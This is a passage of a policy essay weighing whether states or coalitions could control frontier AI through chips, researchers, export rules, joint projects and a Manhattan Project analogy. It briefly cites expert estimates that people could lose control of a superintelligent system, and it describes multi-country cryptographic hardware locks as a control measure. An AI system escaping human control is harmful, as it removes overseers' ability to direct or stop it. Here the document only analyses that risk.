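A government could also control the company without controlling its AI. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former frontier researchers how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligent system. The answers typically ranged from 10% to 80%, though 12 people are too few to represent the field. If a project took charge of the laboratories and then built a system it could not direct, it would have gained very little national control.

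Other objections concern whether the state should do this. Chessen and Martell prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo that would fund energy, data, safety research and ways of spreading AI through the economy. They fear that a secret military project would damage public trust, as they think nuclear power's link with weapons did. The R Street Institute argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people have demanded central control over every major technological revolution. By contrast, Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that private owners should not hold something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. These arguments don't depend on how chips or researchers are distributed, so better data on either would not settle them.

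### Denying frontier AI to rivals

The argument from monopoly works best for control by denial. To deny a rival frontier AI, the United States would have to stop new chips from reaching it, close the rental market for chips, protect American models from theft and copying, and keep methods from spreading. Success with one of these doesn't make up for failure with another, because a rival that steals a model's weights needs chips only to run it, and a rival with a better training method needs fewer chips to train its own model.

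In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue against seeking exclusive control because rivals would sabotage the attempt. In their view, a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. The state would spy on the project, then interfere with training runs, attack the data centres over the internet and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each side would know this and hold back from seeking exclusive control. The three call this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

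Their objection would apply even to a country with a complete monopoly on inputs, because a rival with no AI chips could still damage a data centre. Harris and Harris provide some evidence that sabotage would be cheap. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre that cost about $2 billion, and the facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris withheld the details, so other experts can't check the claim.

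Critics have several replies. AI improves gradually and much of the work happens inside companies, so a rival may not know when to act. An attack would only delay a laboratory that keeps copies of its models and spreads training over several sites. Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and leaders may doubt that anyone would do it to prevent a danger that is still theoretical. Data centres can also become harder to attack, and the same operator thought that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

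If China could disrupt an American project, the United States could probably disrupt a Chinese one, and the country with more data centres could lose more of them and still continue. A rival may also prefer theft to sabotage, because theft gives it the technology. Harris and Harris describe a sequence in which China copies what it needs from an American laboratory, sabotages the laboratory's further work and lets its own companies finish developing the technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are therefore right that a bid for exclusive control would be dangerous, but the evidence that sabotage would reliably prevent one is weak.

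A more modest kind of denial is already working to some extent. The United States has kept the best chips scarce in China and could probably keep Chinese developers months behind. This would not keep frontier AI out of China for good, but the delay would help a government that wanted time to repair software before its rivals could attack it.

### An independent programme in China

China has most of what it needs to build models near the frontier. Its yearly chip production could fill eleven clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though with weaker memory and networks. Most of the leading researchers who trained in China now work there. But its most powerful chips still need foreign memory, so a programme that used only Chinese factories would be much smaller.

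Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. Harris and Harris point to a Chinese plan, announced in early 2025, to invest a trillion yuan in AI. They value it at $275 billion after adjusting for China's lower prices, compared with $137 billion at market exchange rates. The adjusted figure is reasonable for buildings and salaries but misleading for imported chips, which cost China at least as much as they cost other buyers.

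Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that developers have already published and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

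The draft is good evidence that a government can plan to control AI developers without a monopoly on chips. Together with the travel restrictions on leading researchers, it would give Beijing power over people and models. Leaving open models alone also fits China's commercial position. These models have won Chinese companies users abroad, and strict controls would give those users a reason to leave. Washington's framework also leaves open models alone, and for now neither government seems willing to restrict the models that spread most easily.

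None of this gives China control of the frontier, because its best models are still seven or eight months behind the best American ones on most measures. A Chinese programme could have complete control of a near-frontier model without having any control over the leading one.

### An independent programme in a middle power

A middle power such as South Korea, Britain or the United Arab Emirates could afford the chips for a large training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 40,000 B300s, which would cost $1.6 billion at $40,000 each. Power, buildings, staff and failed experiments would cost much more than the chips over several years, but a rich country could still afford them.

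South Korea may also have enough people. DeepSeek credits 356 people on its papers. The Carnegie sample has 487 authors in South Korea and covers 40% of the conference's authors, so the true number is probably about 1,200. But few of them have trained a frontier model, and American companies can pay far more.

American consent is the harder requirement. US export law covers nearly all advanced chips, including those made in Taiwan. The Emirati company G42 has permission to buy 35,000 Nvidia chips. If all were B300s running at a third of their peak speed, they could complete the trillion-parameter training run in under four weeks, but G42 would need American permission again for its next generation of chips. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a move towards a "global licensing system centered on Washington", in which other countries may need White House approval to train frontier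 models. This overstates current law, since many countries can still buy chips without a licence, but it fairly describes the power Washington could use.

Access to finished models is also uncertain. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" under the American framework. An ally that helps make the chips could therefore still have to wait for access to the models.

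Middle powers have a few ways to reduce this dependence. They can run open-weight models on chips they already own, and nobody can revoke that access, though the models are a few months behind the frontier. South Korea and the Netherlands also control parts of the supply chain that the United States can't quickly replace. They could demand guaranteed access to models in return for memory chips or lithography machines, though the United States could respond by restricting American parts. A country that only buys chips has much less to bargain with.

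### Control by a coalition

A coalition of the United States and its partners comes closest to the monopoly the argument depends on. Its members design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, but they have no similar control over researchers. A coalition could slow a Chinese programme more than the United States could alone, but it could not prevent one.

The partners would also have to keep agreeing. Harris and Harris argue that if an American project relied on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, the United States would in effect become responsible for defending TSMC and SK Hynix. Each partner would want something in return, most obviously a share in the resulting AI.

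Bostrom's proposal for open global investment is one way to provide that share, although the coalition would consist of investors rather than governments. Foreigners, including rival governments, could buy into a publicly listed AGI company, up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks governments could adopt this quickly because company law and property rights already exist.

Owning shares would not necessarily bring influence, however. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes each, purely as an illustration. If founders held 1% of the shares in the class with 1,000 votes and everyone else held the other 99% with one vote each, the founders would have

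1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91% of the votes.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be more equal than American nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 when very few people own everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared the project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership. The comparison is useful for profits but much less useful for control, because the host government could still overrule every shareholder.

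One of his technical suggestions would give other countries an enforceable veto. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres' hardware would run only while enough of them kept sending messages signed with those keys. If nine countries held keys and four messages were required, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the hardware. But the other countries would have to trust that American engineers couldn't bypass the lock, and Washington would have to accept that foreign governments could switch off its most valuable technology.

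The main alternatives to national control are projects that governments run jointly. Some people propose a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up and that having staff from many countries would make secrets hard to keep. Others would model the project on Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in the 1960s, whose members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Intelsat built a global network, but the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival called Intersputnik. Any coalition that leaves China out should expect China to set up a rival too.

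Smaller countries may also gain from a joint project, even if its system runs some months behind the best in the world. If several European and Asian countries combined their chips and researchers, they would have a system that Washington could not switch off by letter. They would still need American licences for new chips, unless they were prepared to use the chokepoints they control.

### The Manhattan Project

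The United States did not have a monopoly on the inputs to the atomic bomb either. Of the scientists who worked on it, Enrico Fermi came from Italy, Hans Bethe from Germany, and Leo Szilard and Edward Teller from Hungary. In 1940 two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. Britain later sent both to America with other scientists. Much of the uranium ore came from the Belgian Congo.

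Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States even agreed not to use the bomb against another country without each other's consent. Yet the US Army ran the project and kept the weapons, and in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from most of the research. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. This history shows that a country can control a technology without a monopoly on talent or materials.

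The Manhattan Project also shows that both foreign and native-born staff can help to end a monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, both passed designs to the Soviet Union. National control also left most elected representatives without a say. Only a few members of Congress knew of the project, and Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned what it was only after Roosevelt's death, as Bostrom notes.

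The comparison with AI breaks down in several places, mostly to the disadvantage of a government that wants a monopoly today:

- The Soviet spies obtained designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and China already has chips that can run it.
- In 1942 no company sold atomic bombs. Frontier AI already has a huge number of paying customers, and rivals can learn from a model's answers without stealing it.
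- The Soviet Union had no working reactor in 1945 and had just lost more than 20 million people in the war. China starts with a large industry and models that are only months behind.
- Many of the émigrés had fled from the enemy and could not go back. A Chinese researcher in California can return to a well-paid job in Beijing.

In one respect, a lead in AI is easier to keep than the American nuclear monopoly was. A few Soviet bombs were enough to end that monopoly, because even a small arsenal can deter an attack. A rival that matches last year's best AI model doesn't end the leader's advantage in the same way, because the leader has a better model by then. The United States could therefore stay ahead in AI for much longer than the four years its nuclear monopoly lasted, without ever having as complete a monopoly.

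### Evidence for and against each form of control

| Form of control | What it needs | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of American laboratories | Authority over developers and skilled testers; no monopoly | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request | No law requires a licence, and open and Chinese models fall outside the framework |
| State-run American project | A fraction of American chips, cleared staff, foreign memory | One-seventh of American compute equals all of China's | Many key staff are foreign, and supply chains are open to sabotage |
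| Denial to rivals | Near-total control of chips, weights and methods | Chip controls have kept Chinese compute scarce | China has its own chips and researchers, and methods spread |
| Chinese programme | Pooled chips, domestic researchers, some foreign parts | Meituan trained a very large model on domestic chips; Beijing can restrict people and exports | Chinese models still trail, and the best memory is foreign |
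| Middle-power programme | Money, experienced staff, American licences | The chips for one large training run cost under $2 billion | Washington can refuse the next generation of chips |
| Control by a coalition | Lasting agreement among chip suppliers | Partners hold nearly every chokepoint in advanced chips | Their interests differ, and China can build outside the coalition |
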